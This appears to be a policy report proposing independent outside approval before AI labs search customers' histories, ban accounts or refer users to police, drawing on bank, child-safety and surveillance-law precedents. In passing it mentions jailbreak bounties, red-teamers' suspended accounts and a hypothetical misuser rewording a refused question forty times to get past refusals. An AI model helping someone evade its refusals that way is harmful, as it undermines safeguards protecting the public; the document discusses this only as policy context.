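US banks have faced this kind of pressure since the 1990s. A bank must file a suspicious activity report when it suspects that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves a crime. It normally has 30 days from detecting the facts, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect, and must also phone the authorities immediately in urgent cases. Unlike an internet company, a bank must also look for suspicious transactions. TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 to failures that included leaving most of its transactions unmonitored, and paid about $3 billion in penalties.

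US law protects banks from customer lawsuits over the suspicious activity reports they file. In *Lee v. Bankers Trust* (1999), a federal appeals court held that this immunity applies even if the bank did not act in good faith. The law also forbids the bank to tell the customer about the report. Secrecy makes sense when the customer is a money launderer who might move the money, but it also prevents an innocent customer from correcting a mistaken report or even learning that one exists. If the bank also closes the account, it may be unable to explain why.

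Banks respond, as one would expect, by filing more reports. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, more than twice as many as a decade earlier.

How many of the reports are useful depends on the measure. For *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018), the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed 19 institutions. They reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed about 640,000 reports, or one for every 25 alerts. At the median bank, about 4% of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. Because banks pay for this system, they have an interest in making it look wasteful.

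The figure also leaves out many uses of the reports, since investigators can search the database without contacting the bank. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies in 2020. More than 70% said they had used reports filed under the bank secrecy laws in their investigations between 2015 and 2018. Those reports include routine records of large cash transactions as well as suspicious activity reports. Most investigators therefore find the database useful, even though most individual reports probably get little attention.

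Takáts explains the over-reporting in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). In his model, the bank knows more than the government about each transaction, and the government relies on the bank's reports to choose whom to investigate. If the fine for a missed case is very high, the bank reports even transactions it doesn't find particularly suspicious. The government then receives more reports but learns less from them, because they no longer separate the worrying cases from the rest. Takáts suggests lowering the fines and charging the bank a fee for each report, so that it has a reason to leave out the weak ones.

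An AI lab's reports could lose their value even faster. A bank report describes a transfer with a known amount and recipient, and it might fit a pattern that investigators recognise. A report that the biotech firm asked many questions about viruses would mean little to anyone who didn't know the firm's research plans.

### Reports of child abuse material

The closest existing duty for AI labs concerns child sexual abuse material. When a US provider becomes aware of such material, it has to alert the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that forwards what it receives to the police. The law does not require providers to search for the material. Van Dort puts the maximum fine for failing to report at $850,000 for companies with at least 100 million monthly users and $600,000 for smaller ones, with higher fines for later violations. As with banks, the law shields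 companies from most lawsuits over their reports.

NCMEC received about 36 million reports in 2023. The number fell to about 20.5 million in 2024, partly because NCMEC let companies combine reports about the same incident. In *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024), Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues at Stanford interviewed platform staff, NCMEC employees and police. They found officers overwhelmed by the volume, but thought the worse problem was that officers couldn't tell which reports involved a child in current danger. Many reports lacked basic information. Some platforms didn't say whether an employee had looked at the file, and if nobody had, NCMEC and the police often needed a warrant to open it.

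The reports have led to the rescue of children, which may justify a high error rate. But a mistaken report that Kashmir Hill described in the New York Times in August 2022 shows how much can go wrong even after a person has checked.

In February 2021, a father in San Francisco noticed that his young son's penis was swollen. A nurse asked for photographs for a doctor to review before a video appointment, and the doctor prescribed antibiotics. The photographs were saved automatically to the father's Google account. Two days later Google disabled the account, and he lost his email, contacts, family photographs and Google-provided phone number.

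Google's software had flagged the images, and its staff reviewed them before the company made a report. Google also looked through the rest of his account and found a video, made six months earlier, that it considered problematic. The video showed a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Hill reports that the father couldn't remember it but said it sounded like a private family moment. The wider search had made an innocent person look more suspicious.

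The police obtained a warrant for everything in the father's Google account, including his searches and location history. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred but couldn't reach him, because his phone number and email address no longer worked. The father sent the police's conclusion to Google and appealed again, but Google refused to restore the account.

Independent sign-off might have helped if the outsider had known to ask about a medical explanation, but one who saw only the images might have agreed with Google's reviewers. Losing the account also made it harder for the father to explain. Most of all, he needed someone who could overturn Google's decision once the police had cleared him. The biotech firm could face the same trouble if the lab banned it, reported it and then ignored the result of the investigation.

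### How reporting duties would change a lab's incentives

Banks and internet companies report so much because a wrongful report mostly hurts the customer, while a missed one can hurt the company. In the earlier example, a wrongful referral caused a loss of 3,000 units and a missed misuser caused a loss of 1,000, so a lab that cared about everyone's losses would refer a customer only if misuse was at least 75% likely. Under rules like those for banks, nearly all of the 3,000 would fall on the customer. Suppose the lab lost only 10 units, for the time spent writing the report, but would owe 1,000 in damages for staying silent about a real misuser. It would then refer any customer whose probability of misuse was above 10 / 1,010, or about 1%.

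In that example, human review left about 28 suspects, of whom 8 were misusers. The lab would report all of them, although each had only a 29% chance of being a misuser. If the damages rose to 2,000, the reporting threshold would fall to about 0.5%, below the 0.9% precision of the classifier's flags. The lab would then do best to report all 1,009 flagged customers to the police and avoid paying for human review.

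Requiring independent sign-off before referrals would counteract this only if the outsider faced different incentives. If victims could sue the outsider for refusing a referral, the outsider would approve nearly all of them. The law could instead protect a lab from damages only if the lab gave an outsider all the evidence and the outsider decided against a referral. The lab would then have a reason to submit doubtful cases instead of quietly dismissing them, which would have been useful in June 2025.

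A duty to report only what a company finds has the opposite problem, because the company can avoid reporting by not looking. De Mello Barreto gives the example of Meta, which reports abuse material on public Facebook pages but can't see it in WhatsApp messages because they are encrypted. AI companies could similarly move towards models that run on the user's own device. Customer-held storage improves the biotech firm's privacy, but it also means the lab knows less and may be held responsible for less, so a lab afraid of lawsuits might come to prefer it.

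Requiring labs to monitor, as banks must, would fix this but bring back the constitutional problem. A more modest rule could require labs to publish what they monitor, so that a lab that stopped monitoring would at least have to disclose it.

Van Dort proposes a tipline like NCMEC's, to which companies would send content that their software had flagged as a serious threat. Independent experts would then decide which cases to pass to the police. The tipline would also catch cases that a company preferred to ignore. But in the invented example, the lab would share the private requests of about 1,000 innocent customers solely because software had flagged them. For biology, it would be better for the lab's trained reviewers to read the requests first and send the experts only the cases that remained suspicious and a sample of those the reviewers had dismissed.

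De Mello Barreto suggests several limits that would also suit such a system. Companies could share only flagged conversations and would have to delete them after a fixed period, and the police could use them only to prevent catastrophic harm. Customers could sue a company that shared their data improperly. Labs would then risk lawsuits over careless reports, a risk that banks mostly don't face under bank law.

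Any sign-off requirement would also have to fit around existing reporting duties. An outsider can't veto a report that US law requires, such as one about child abuse material, and waiting several days for approval might breach the EU's duty to report threats promptly. In such cases the outsider could decide only how much of the customer's data to include in the report, and could review the decision to report afterwards. If the law also forbade the lab to tell the customer about the report, as it does with banks, the outsider would be the only person who could object on the customer's behalf.

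## How does independent approval work in surveillance law?

Police and intelligence agencies need outside approval for many of the kinds of searches that AI labs make on their own authority. These rules bind governments, so they don't apply to a private company searching its own records. But they offer decades of experience with requiring approval, including figures on how often approvers refuse.

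### The ordinary search warrant

In the United States, a police officer who wants to search a home normally applies to a judge. The officer states the facts in an affidavit, a written statement made under oath, so a deliberate lie is a crime. The judge must find probable cause, which the Supreme Court has described as a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. The warrant must also describe the place to be searched and the things the police may take. For example, a warrant for a stolen television doesn't allow an officer to read the letters in a desk drawer.

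In 1948, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a judge should decide whether the evidence justifies a search because a police officer, though able to draw reasonable conclusions from it, is "engaged in the often competitive enterprise of ferreting out crime". Applying in advance also puts what the officer knew in writing, so the results of the search can't influence that account later.

In an emergency, the police may enter a home without a warrant, for example if someone inside is in danger or is about to destroy evidence. A judge examines their reasons only afterwards, usually because a defendant has challenged the evidence. The police can also secure a home while they apply for a warrant. In *Illinois v. McArthur* (2001), the Supreme Court allowed officers to stop a man from entering his home alone for about two hours while a colleague got a warrant. Preserving a customer's flagged data without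 opening it, while a lab waits for approval, follows the same logic.

In practice, the judge's check is often brief. *Unwarranted Warrants* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) found that judges in Utah eventually approved 98% of more than 33,000 electronic applications filed over three years, and over 93% on the first submission. The median review took three minutes. Judges opened, reviewed and approved one in ten applications in a minute or less. After allowing for the applications' length and complexity, de Figueiredo and colleagues concluded that judges probably hadn't read many of them carefully or in full.

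Inadequate review of warrants can be fatal. In March 2020, police in Louisville, Kentucky, broke down Breonna Taylor's door under a warrant that let them enter by force without knocking, and killed her. She was not a suspect. The judge had reportedly signed five such warrants in twelve minutes, and investigators later found that officers had lied in the application.

### Searching phone records the government already held

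From 2006, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears the government's applications in secret, authorised the US National Security Agency (NSA) to collect records of practically all American phone calls. The records included which number called which, but not what anyone said. The public learned of the programme in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents to the press.

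Since the NSA already had the records, the most important rules governed whose records analysts could look up. An analyst started with one phone number, called a seed, and retrieved the numbers it had been in contact with, then the contacts of those numbers, and so on. Before using a seed, the analyst needed one of 22 designated NSA officials to find a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that it was associated with terrorism. This standard requires specific facts that would make a reasonable person suspect the link, so a hunch isn't enough, but it is easier to meet than probable cause.

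In January 2014, President Obama announced that the surveillance court, instead of NSA officials, would decide when the NSA could search the database. According to the US Department of Justice (2014), a judge had to find reasonable suspicion before each search, which was the same test as before. The only exception was a true emergency. This is the closest precedent for requiring independent approval before a lab searches its customers' stored traffic, because the agency already held the data and the only change was who approved each search.

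The number of approved seeds fell from 423 in 2013 to 161 in 2014. emptywheel's *I Con the Record's Annual Transparency™* (2015), a blog post about the government's figures, suggests that the NSA may search less when it has to tell a court whom it is searching for. But it also points out that a major terrorist attack in 2013 would have increased searches that year. Benton Institute's *NSA queried phone records of just 248 people despite massive data sweep* reports fewer than 300 searches for 2012, so the fall from that year might be less than half. The NSA was also under intense public criticism by 2014, and the published counts don't include seeds that the court refused. Court approval may have discouraged weak requests, but these figures can't prove it.

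At the same time, Obama made another change that may have protected more people. He limited analysts to following contacts two steps out from a seed, down from three. If each number was in contact with 40 others and none of the contacts overlapped, three steps would reach about 65,600 numbers (40 + 1,600 + 64,000), while two steps would reach 1,640. On these invented figures, the limit cut the reach of each search by a factor of 40, whereas the number of seeds fell by a factor of about 2.6.

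### Two gates in the United Kingdom

The UK uses a "double lock" for its most intrusive surveillance methods. If an intelligence agency wants to intercept someone's calls, a minister must decide that this is necessary and proportionate. A judicial commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, must then approve the minister's decision. Police hacking of phones and computers works similarly, except that a chief officer makes the initial decision. An urgent warrant can take effect immediately, but a commissioner must review it within three working days, and it ends if the commissioner refuses to approve it.

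Refusals are rare. In 2024, commissioners at the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) considered 6,095 warrants for targeted interception and hacking and refused nine, or about 0.15%, according to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). Across all the powers they oversee, they refused 13 applications and asked for clarification in 93 cases. They approved most of those 93 after the agency explained or revised the application.

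The other approval process covers communications data, such as who called whom, when and from where. Police used to approve their own requests for this data. After the EU's highest court ruled against such arrangements in 2016, the UK set up an independent office to approve requests instead. The office began work in 2019 and is now part of IPCO. Its trained staff, who are not judges, decide hundreds of thousands of requests a year.

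| Communications data requests to IPCO | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 223,322 | 320,539 |
| Authorised | 199,482 (89.3%) | 291,345 (90.9%) |
| Returned for more work | 23,596 (10.6%) | 29,129 (9.1%) |
| Rejected | 244 (0.1%) | 65 (0.02%) |
| Withdrawn without a decision | 3,051 | 8,558 |

In 2025, IPCO authorised 316,961 of 349,097 applications, according to EconoTimes' *UK Minister Defends Investigatory Powers as Act's 10th Anniversary Nears* (2026).

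The office aims to decide urgent requests within six working hours, the next most urgent by the end of the next working day, and routine ones by the end of the sixth working day. About half of the requests in 2024 were routine.

The agencies also found a way around independent approval. It covers compulsory requests, so it is a much weaker safeguard if an agency can ask a willing company for data. IPCO's inspectors learned that MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, had arrangements under which companies handed over data voluntarily. The official code of practice told agencies not to invite phone and internet companies to do this. MI5 and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, argued that their approach complied with the code. The commissioner concluded that they had made an error, though he accepted that following the rule strictly would be unworkable. In June 2025, the government removed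 the rule from the code.

### Europe's test of independence

In *Prokuratuur* (2021), the leading European case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a court or independent body must review investigators' access to phone records beforehand or, in a justified emergency, shortly afterwards. The case involved a woman in Estonia whom a court had convicted of theft and other offences. The evidence against her included phone records that investigators had obtained with a prosecutor's approval.

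The Court rejected Estonia's argument that its prosecutors were independent because the law required them to look for evidence in the suspect's favour as well as against it. It held that whoever approves access must be separate from the authority requesting it, uninvolved in the investigation and neutral between the two sides. Estonian prosecutors didn't meet these conditions because they directed investigations and then argued the cases at trial. The Court also held that a later review by a judge can't make up for a missing review beforehand, because the purpose of prior review is to prevent unjustified access.

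A later case, *La Quadrature du Net* (2024), allowed lighter rules for less intrusive steps. It concerned a French agency that warned people who shared copyrighted files online, with stronger measures for those who kept doing it. The Court let the agency match internet addresses to names without prior approval, under strict conditions. But a court or independent body had to approve before the agency connected a repeat offender's name with the works they had shared, because by then the combined information might reveal a lot about the person's private life. The Court added that this review could not be fully automated.

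### Do these bodies approve almost everything?

The bodies that review surveillance requests approve most of them, and critics call these bodies rubber stamps. Defenders reply that agencies drop or improve weak requests before a reviewer can refuse them. Both explanations predict high approval rates, so the rates alone can't show which is right.

For example, the two invented decision-makers from the base-rate example both approve 95% of justified requests, but the careful one approves 20% of unjustified requests and the lax one approves 80%. If 95% of requests are justified, the careful one approves about 91% of all requests and the lax one about 94%, which is too close to tell them apart. If only 29% are justified, as after the lab's human review in that example, they approve about 42% and 84%. A high approval rate is therefore a bad sign only when there is separate reason to think that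 many requests are weak.

Counting refusals also misses much of what approvers do. The US surveillance court modified 141 orders for business records in 2013, when the government made 178 such applications. According to emptywheel, the government had described the court's changes in earlier years as mostly requirements for handling data and reporting back, so the court may have restricted what agencies did with the records without sparing many people from being searched. In 2014 it modified only four applications, but it is unclear from the number alone whether the applications had improved or the court had become less strict.

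The best evidence for defenders of independent approval is that IPCO sent back 29,129 requests for communications data in 2024, which it presents as proof of close scrutiny. The most common reason, cited 8,320 times, was that the applicant had not shown the data was necessary. Staff cited proportionality 5,710 times, but they also cited problems with dates and times 4,752 times and a wrongly ticked or unticked box 4,704 times. Correcting a date makes a request more accurate, but it doesn't protect a person whom the police had no good reason to investigate.

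We would need to know what changed before IPCO approved returned requests to judge how much the returns protected people. They protected people much more if police usually gave up or asked for a week of records instead of a year than if police usually added a paragraph of justification and received the same data. The reasons for the 8,558 withdrawals matter too, because an officer may withdraw a request after realising that it is weak or because the suspect has already confessed.

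An oversight body could test approvers more directly by planting flawed applications among the real ones and counting how many they catch. It could also give the same application to two approvers who don't know about each other, or compare the time spent on an application with its length, as de Figueiredo and colleagues did in Utah. Another option is to check how often searches find the predicted evidence, though police could improve that figure by seizing trivial items.

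### What makes a gate work or fail?

A written standard lets an approver hold applicants to specific requirements. IPCO's staff can send back a request because it doesn't explain why the data is necessary, so the officer knows what is missing. The NSA's test applied to each seed, so a general claim that the database helped fight terrorism couldn't justify a particular search.

An approver who sees only the applicant's evidence can't do much about a false or mistaken account. The judge in Breonna Taylor's case saw only what the police had written. IPCO's *Investigation into the provision of false evidence to the High Court* (2026) concerns an MI5 informant known as Agent X. MI5 had falsely told two courts that it had kept to its policy of neither confirming nor denying whether he worked for it. The truth came out because a BBC journalist had a recording of a phone call in which an MI5 officer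 discussed Agent X. According to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation*, MI5 officers failed in their duty to be candid, and MI5 should have checked further before giving information to IPCO.

Independent approval can also miss honest mistakes. Martin (2026), in *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices*, reports that GCHQ wrongly linked innocent people to terrorism because an unusual app made its method of identifying suspects unreliable. On five occasions, officers stopped and detained people at ports or airports and downloaded the contents of their devices. IPCO judged that GCHQ could not have foreseen the problem. A reviewer who read only GCHQ's account of these people would have had no reason to doubt it.

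An approver needs the right to see the underlying documents. In 2023, inspectors from the UK's Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) asked the Foreign Office for documents it had cited in applications for secret operations abroad. The Foreign Secretary refused in July 2024, and officials said a summary was enough. The commissioner got the documents two months later, after formally requesting them under his power to compel disclosure.

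Both fast and slow approvals cause problems. Tech Policy Press' *Electronic Warrants Undermine Our Rights* argues that having to visit a judge used to discourage police from applying unless they were confident, and that electronic systems have removed this useful deterrent. When approvals are slow, applicants look for a faster route. The share of British data requests marked for a decision within six hours more than doubled from 2019 to April 2024, when it reached 25%. Inspectors found that some agencies were misusing the label, which slowed routine requests. After the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) pressed them, the share fell to 18% by November. IPCO has also warned that further budget cuts could slow decisions. Its 2025/26 budget, which covers inspections as well as approvals, is £15.31 million, about 4% less than the year before.

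Most approvers also hear only one side, since telling a suspect about a planned search would defeat its purpose. The NSA's bulk collection programme shows the danger most clearly. Judges of the surveillance court approved it dozens of times from May 2006, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a database of court cases. In 2014, the US government's independent privacy board concluded that the programme exceeded what the law allowed, according to the law firm Hunton. A federal appeals court that had heard lawyers for both sides agreed in 2015. Even if judges had approved every seed correctly, that would not have made the programme lawful. Congress ended the bulk collection that year and arranged for outside lawyers to argue before the surveillance court in important cases.

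Britain has a way to hear the other side without telling the person concerned. In November 2026, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), judges of the tribunal that hears complaints about surveillance, ruled on how much to reveal about an order the government may have given Apple. They held part of the hearing without Apple or the campaign groups that had also complained. A lawyer appointed to assist the tribunal could attend the secret sessions and made arguments that supported the interests of those excluded. This was a court case about the government's powers. Doing the same for 300,000 data requests a year would be far too expensive, but it would be more affordable for a few hundred of the most intrusive decisions.

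Outsiders can judge these systems only if they have the figures. The NSA's count of approved seeds became public after Snowden's leaks, so nobody outside government could have questioned it earlier. IPCO now publishes its refusals, returns and reasons every year, so both sides of the rubber-stamp argument can cite them. Outsiders also need to know what each figure counts. In November 2026, Britain's security minister said that authorities had approved more than 350,000 targeted requests for communications data in 2025. IPCO's report for that year lists several totals that measure different things, and dividing the minister's figure by the 349,097 applications IPCO received would give an approval rate above 100%.

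## What would independent sign-off look like at an AI lab?

The British office that approves requests for communications data decides nearly 900 a day, using trained staff and a written standard. As of early December 2026, no AI lab has anything similar, and nobody appears to have published a plan for outside approval of the steps between an automated flag and a ban or referral. Several people have proposed parts of such a plan, mostly for related problems.

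### Proposals so far

De Mello Barreto suggests that independent boards review patterns of monitoring to prevent scope creep, the gradual spread of a safety measure to new purposes. Such a board might notice that a classifier had started flagging ordinary gene therapy. It would not look at individual cases, so it couldn't help the imagined biotech firm when a lab wanted to search the firm's history.

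People who test AI models for flaws have asked for something closer to independent sign-off. Their work looks like misuse because they send a model the same requests an attacker would. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. It proposed that labs let universities and nonprofits decide which researchers get access. Each organisation would have its own API keys and be responsible for any misuse of them. The University of Michigan already acts as a trusted intermediary for research on Meta's user data. A lab unwilling to share the decision could instead commit to a transparent appeals process for suspended researchers, ideally with independent review.

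*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI afterwards extended its legal protection to some academic safety research, and that Anthropic began paying people who found serious jailbreaks. Neither change gave outsiders any say over suspensions.

A university that vouches for a researcher does so before any requests are flagged, so the lab knows to expect alarming ones. A gene therapy association could vouch for the biotech firm in the same way, but it would know nothing about the firm's end users.

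Cheon and colleagues set out eight conditions for referring a conversation to the police. Among other things, facts in the conversation must show a serious risk to life or physical safety, and a person, who can be a company employee, must review the referral first. The outside decision-maker they propose is a judge, who would have to approve any use of the conversation to punish the user for the conversation itself, but the police would already have it by then.

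Alex Turner, a safety researcher, resigned from Google DeepMind over a Pentagon contract, according to OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026). He had drafted a procedure for reviewing government contracts, *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*. Seven senior employees would check sensitive contracts against two written standards, usually within ten business days. Members from the sales side would recuse themselves from their own teams' deals. The group could not block a contract, but a yearly report, visible only to the company's AI employees, would count how often leaders overruled its findings. Turner wrote in Transformer that the proposal went to Google DeepMind's chief executive and then to senior policy staff, who never replied.

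Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, is the best-known outside panel with binding powers over a technology company. Two of its members, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), urge AI labs in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* to set up bodies that make specific decisions and publish their reasons. They have a stake in the idea, but their conditions are sensible: funding the company can't take back, fixed terms, removal only for cause, and a clear line between binding decisions and advice. Engadget reported in *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* that no company besides Meta had publicly shown interest in working with the Board.

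### Who could decide?

A lab could give the decision to a separate office of its own, a panel it pays for, a body shared by several labs, or a court or regulator.

| Decision-maker | Independence | Speed | Expertise | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate internal office | Weak, because it shares the lab's interests | Minutes to hours | Good, if it has its own biologists | Data stays inside the lab |
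| Panel paid by the lab | Depends on who controls funding and appointments | Hours with staff on call, months without | The lab can recruit for it | A few outsiders see data |
| Shared industry body | Independent of each lab but not of the industry | Hours with staff on call | Good, because labs can share scarce specialists | One body sees cases from several labs |
| Court or regulator | Strong | Days to months | Weak without advisers | The government sees data |

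Sign-off from an internal office that reported to the lab's board instead of its safety team could technically count as independent. But the office's staff would work for the company that victims would sue and, in a case like the threat against Anthropic's CEO, for the person threatened.

A panel paid by the lab can do better, though the history of Meta's Oversight Board shows how much depends on the way the panel is set up. One of the Board's founding members wrote in Just Security that Meta chose many of the first members, while the Board now recruits its own. Meta also chose the Board's first case about an account ban, and ordinary users can't bring complaints about bans to the Board. The decision in that case, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), upheld the permanent removal of an Instagram user who had threatened a journalist. The ban dated from 2025, and the Board was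 consulting experts in January 2026 and published its decision in June. A lab's panel would need people on call who could answer the same afternoon.

A single lab may have too few serious biology cases to keep a virologist on call every night, but several labs could split the cost through a shared review body. That body could also notice when one lab accuses a firm that another has just cleared. But a mistaken decision could spread to every lab the firm buys from, and competitors who jointly decide which customers to refuse could break competition law. The body should therefore rule on each lab's request separately and never keep a shared blacklist.

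Courts and regulators are the most independent, but using one would give the government access to the customer's data. In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, Diab discusses a proposal for an independent commission that, like Van Dort's tipline, would screen AI companies' reports before they reached the police. Canada already has a similar agency for suspicious bank transactions. Diab objects that the commission would still be working from fragments of language. Before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI had only the shooter's conversations, while the police had made several mental-health calls to the shooter's home and had seized guns there, which they returned after the lawful owner petitioned for them.

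A public commission could at least combine the two kinds of information if it had access to police records, which a private panel would not have. That would help it decide on referrals, but the lab would have to give a conversation to a public body before anyone outside the lab had agreed that it should.

A regulator may be more useful for checking the lab's rules than for deciding individual cases. Canada's bill already includes a disclosure duty of this kind. JCCF, a legal advocacy group that opposes the provision, says in *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* that companies will probably read the duty as encouragement to report more.

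For API customers, a shared private body looks like the best of the four, as long as each lab pays a fixed levy and can't choose who hears its case. Until one exists, a lab could hire its own panel on the same terms.

### A workable design

The sign-off requirement described below would apply to API customers whom a lab suspects of serious misuse, such as weapons work or major hacking. The lab could still close a spammer's account without sign-off.

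| Step | Outside approval | Standard | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block an answer, preserve data unopened, or switch the user to a more cautious model | None | An automated flag | The restriction ends after 48 hours unless the panel extends it |
| Read the flagged exchange | None, but the reviewer must have relevant training | An automated flag | None |
| Search the customer's wider history | One panel member | Specific facts that suggest serious misuse and that the customer's known work doesn't explain | 24 hours |
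| Name the customer to other labs | One panel member, afterwards | A trained reviewer has confirmed the suspicion | 24 hours after the warning |
| Close the account | Two panel members | Serious misuse is more likely than not, after the customer has had a chance to explain | Five working days |
| Refer the case to the police | Two panel members | Facts that show a serious risk to life, and either imminent harm or concrete preparation | 24 hours |

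The last standard adapts the conditions of Cheon and colleagues, who would normally require an imminent threat to an identifiable target. They allow a narrow exception when a conversation reveals concrete preparations but no date or target. Without that exception, the standard would exclude most biological plots.

The cautious model is included partly because of the Instagram case, in which the Oversight Board criticised Meta for having no option for very serious violations between its ordinary system of penalties and a permanent ban. If the panel refuses a ban in a biology case, the cautious model could stay in place for up to 14 more days.

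A named employee would sign each application. It would contain the full flagged exchange, the customer's stated purpose, the false alarm rate for customers in that field, and exactly which users, dates and topics the lab wanted to search. The employee would also have to include any evidence that the customer was innocent, say whether the lab had asked the customer for an explanation, and disclose any conflict of interest, such as a competing product or a threat against the lab's staff.

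A clerk would check that the panel member had no ties to the customer, then remove the customer's name. The panel member would read the traffic on the lab's systems, without keeping a copy, before seeing the lab's argument. If the lab wanted to refer the customer to the police, the panel would also decide what the police received. Cheon and colleagues recommend sending only relevant excerpts and the necessary identifying details, and requiring the police to use legal process to get anything more.

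The panel will sometimes miss a deadline. Turner's framework lets a contract go ahead if the reviewers issue no finding in time. At a lab, that rule would let anyone get applications through by sending the panel more than it could review before the deadline. A missed deadline should therefore never authorise a search, ban or referral, though the lab could keep the cautious model in place until the panel answered.

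The lab could search or call the police immediately if it believed that waiting would endanger someone's life. It would then have to apply to the panel within 24 hours, and the panel would decide within three working days. If the panel disagreed, the lab would delete its notes from the search, or send the police a written correction.

A tamper-proof log would record each application, the decision and its reasons, the time it took and any use of the emergency path. It would also list flags the lab's reviewers dismissed, so the panel could examine a random sample of them each month.

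### The biotech firm, hour by hour

At 9:00 on a Monday, the classifier flags six questions about changing which cells a harmless virus can enter, all from one user of the biotech firm's tool. The software withholds two answers and preserves the past 30 days of data unopened. It also sends this user's biology questions to the more cautious model, while the firm's other users see no change.

At 10:30, a trained reviewer reads the six questions, which fit gene therapy but could also fit something worse. The reviewer calls the firm's named contact, who is on a flight. At 11:30, the lab applies to search three weeks of the user's history. The clerk passes the file to a virologist on duty, who approves the search at 13:30 but limits it to ten days and to questions about biology.

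Suppose the user is innocent. The reviewer finds a dosing problem and the date of a meeting with a drug regulator, and clears the user by 14:30. By 15:00, the user has normal access again after six hours of worse answers. The reviewer has read ten days of one person's work, and the virologist has read six questions. The next day, the lab tells the firm what it searched and why. If the contact had answered the phone, the lab might not have needed to search.

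Now suppose the user is planning an attack. Everything is the same until 13:30, because nobody can yet tell the two cases apart. By 14:30, the reviewer has found that the questions are unrelated to the employer's work and that the user reworded one refused question forty times. The lab blocks the user's code and describes the pattern to other labs. The warning needs no approval because it doesn't name the firm.

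At 15:30, the lab asks for permission to make a referral and to ask only the firm's director who the user is. Two panel members approve both requests at 18:00. They limit the report to the user's identity, the firm's contact details and fourteen exchanges, which keeps the other users' designs out of it. The director matches the code to a researcher at a client company, and the lab calls the authorities at 19:00.

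Requiring sign-off has delayed the search by two hours and the referral by two and a half. The user had only the cautious model during the first delay and no access through the firm's tool during the second. If the reviewer had found a message at 14:30 suggesting that the user already had a dangerous agent, the lab would have called the authorities within minutes and applied for approval the next day.

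If the reviewer mistakenly clears the attacker at 10:30, the panel hears about the case only if the monthly sample includes it. If the virologist wrongly refuses the search, the attacker stays on the cautious model for up to two weeks, and another flag might give the lab enough evidence to apply again.

### How many people would it take?

Anthropic says it banned about 1.45 million accounts in one earlier half-year, or about 7,900 a day. An outside panel that spent 15 minutes on each would need nearly 2,000 hours a day. That would take about 250 people working eight-hour days, seven days a week, or about 350 with weekends off. The Chinese news report that counted Anthropic's reversed bans gives a much higher total of 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. Reviewing those at the same pace would take nearly 2,000 people working every day.

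No lab will pay for this, and there is little reason to want it. Many of these bans probably involve spam, fraud or duplicate accounts, and Anthropic's totals don't separate API customers from people using its chat app.

For law enforcement referrals, the need for night cover would matter more to staffing than the number of cases. The total reported in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) works out at about two a day, although OpenAI gave no baseline for comparison. If two panel members spent three hours each on every referral, they would need about 13 hours a day between them. Keeping even one person on call around the clock takes four or five full-time staff.

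The two sets of figures come from different companies, so they don't show what share of bans leads to a referral. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, found that the criteria, volumes and error rates of referrals were almost entirely hidden from the public.

No lab publishes the number of history searches, so it is harder to estimate. In the invented base-rate example, the panel would receive about 28 cases instead of 1,009 if approval were required only after a reviewer had read the flagged exchange.

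### Objections

**Delay.** The hours in the biotech example assume that everyone does their job promptly. The panel might be short of staff, and a misuser can do a lot in an afternoon with a model that works on its own. The cautious model deals with most of this problem in biology, since the lab can impose it without asking. It works less well for hacking, because an attacker using stolen credentials may finish within an hour, and the lab may have to search the account immediately to find and warn other victims. In many hacking cases, the emergency path would become the normal one, and the panel would be checking searches a day later. That would protect customers less than sign-off before the search, but more than they are protected now.

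**More people reading private data.** A firm that wants fewer strangers reading its research might object to adding a panel member. But the panel member reads much less than the lab's reviewer would. Suppose a flagged exchange takes up 5 pages and a customer's history 300. With 28 applications, the panel reads 140 extra pages, and refusing a single search saves 300. Sign-off therefore reduces total reading if the panel refuses more than about one search in 60, or narrows enough of them. The risk also depends on who does the reading. A virologist on the panel would understand an unpublished design much better than most reviewers, and might one day work for a competitor. Members would need to accept strict confidentiality terms and limits on their later jobs, which would make it harder to recruit good ones.

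**Leaked detection methods.** Every outsider who learns how a lab finds misusers could leak it, and a body serving several labs could expose all of their methods at once. But the panel's main job is to judge what the customer did, which it can do by reading the traffic. It needs to know how often a classifier is wrong, but not how it works. Turner's framework handles a similar problem in classified contracts by having two or three members with security clearance give the others a summary that leaves out the secrets. A lab could likewise brief a few members on its methods. Telling customers why they lost access is riskier, because detailed reasons would help a real misuser try again. The lab could tell the customer which exchanges caused the problem without revealing the score that triggered the review.

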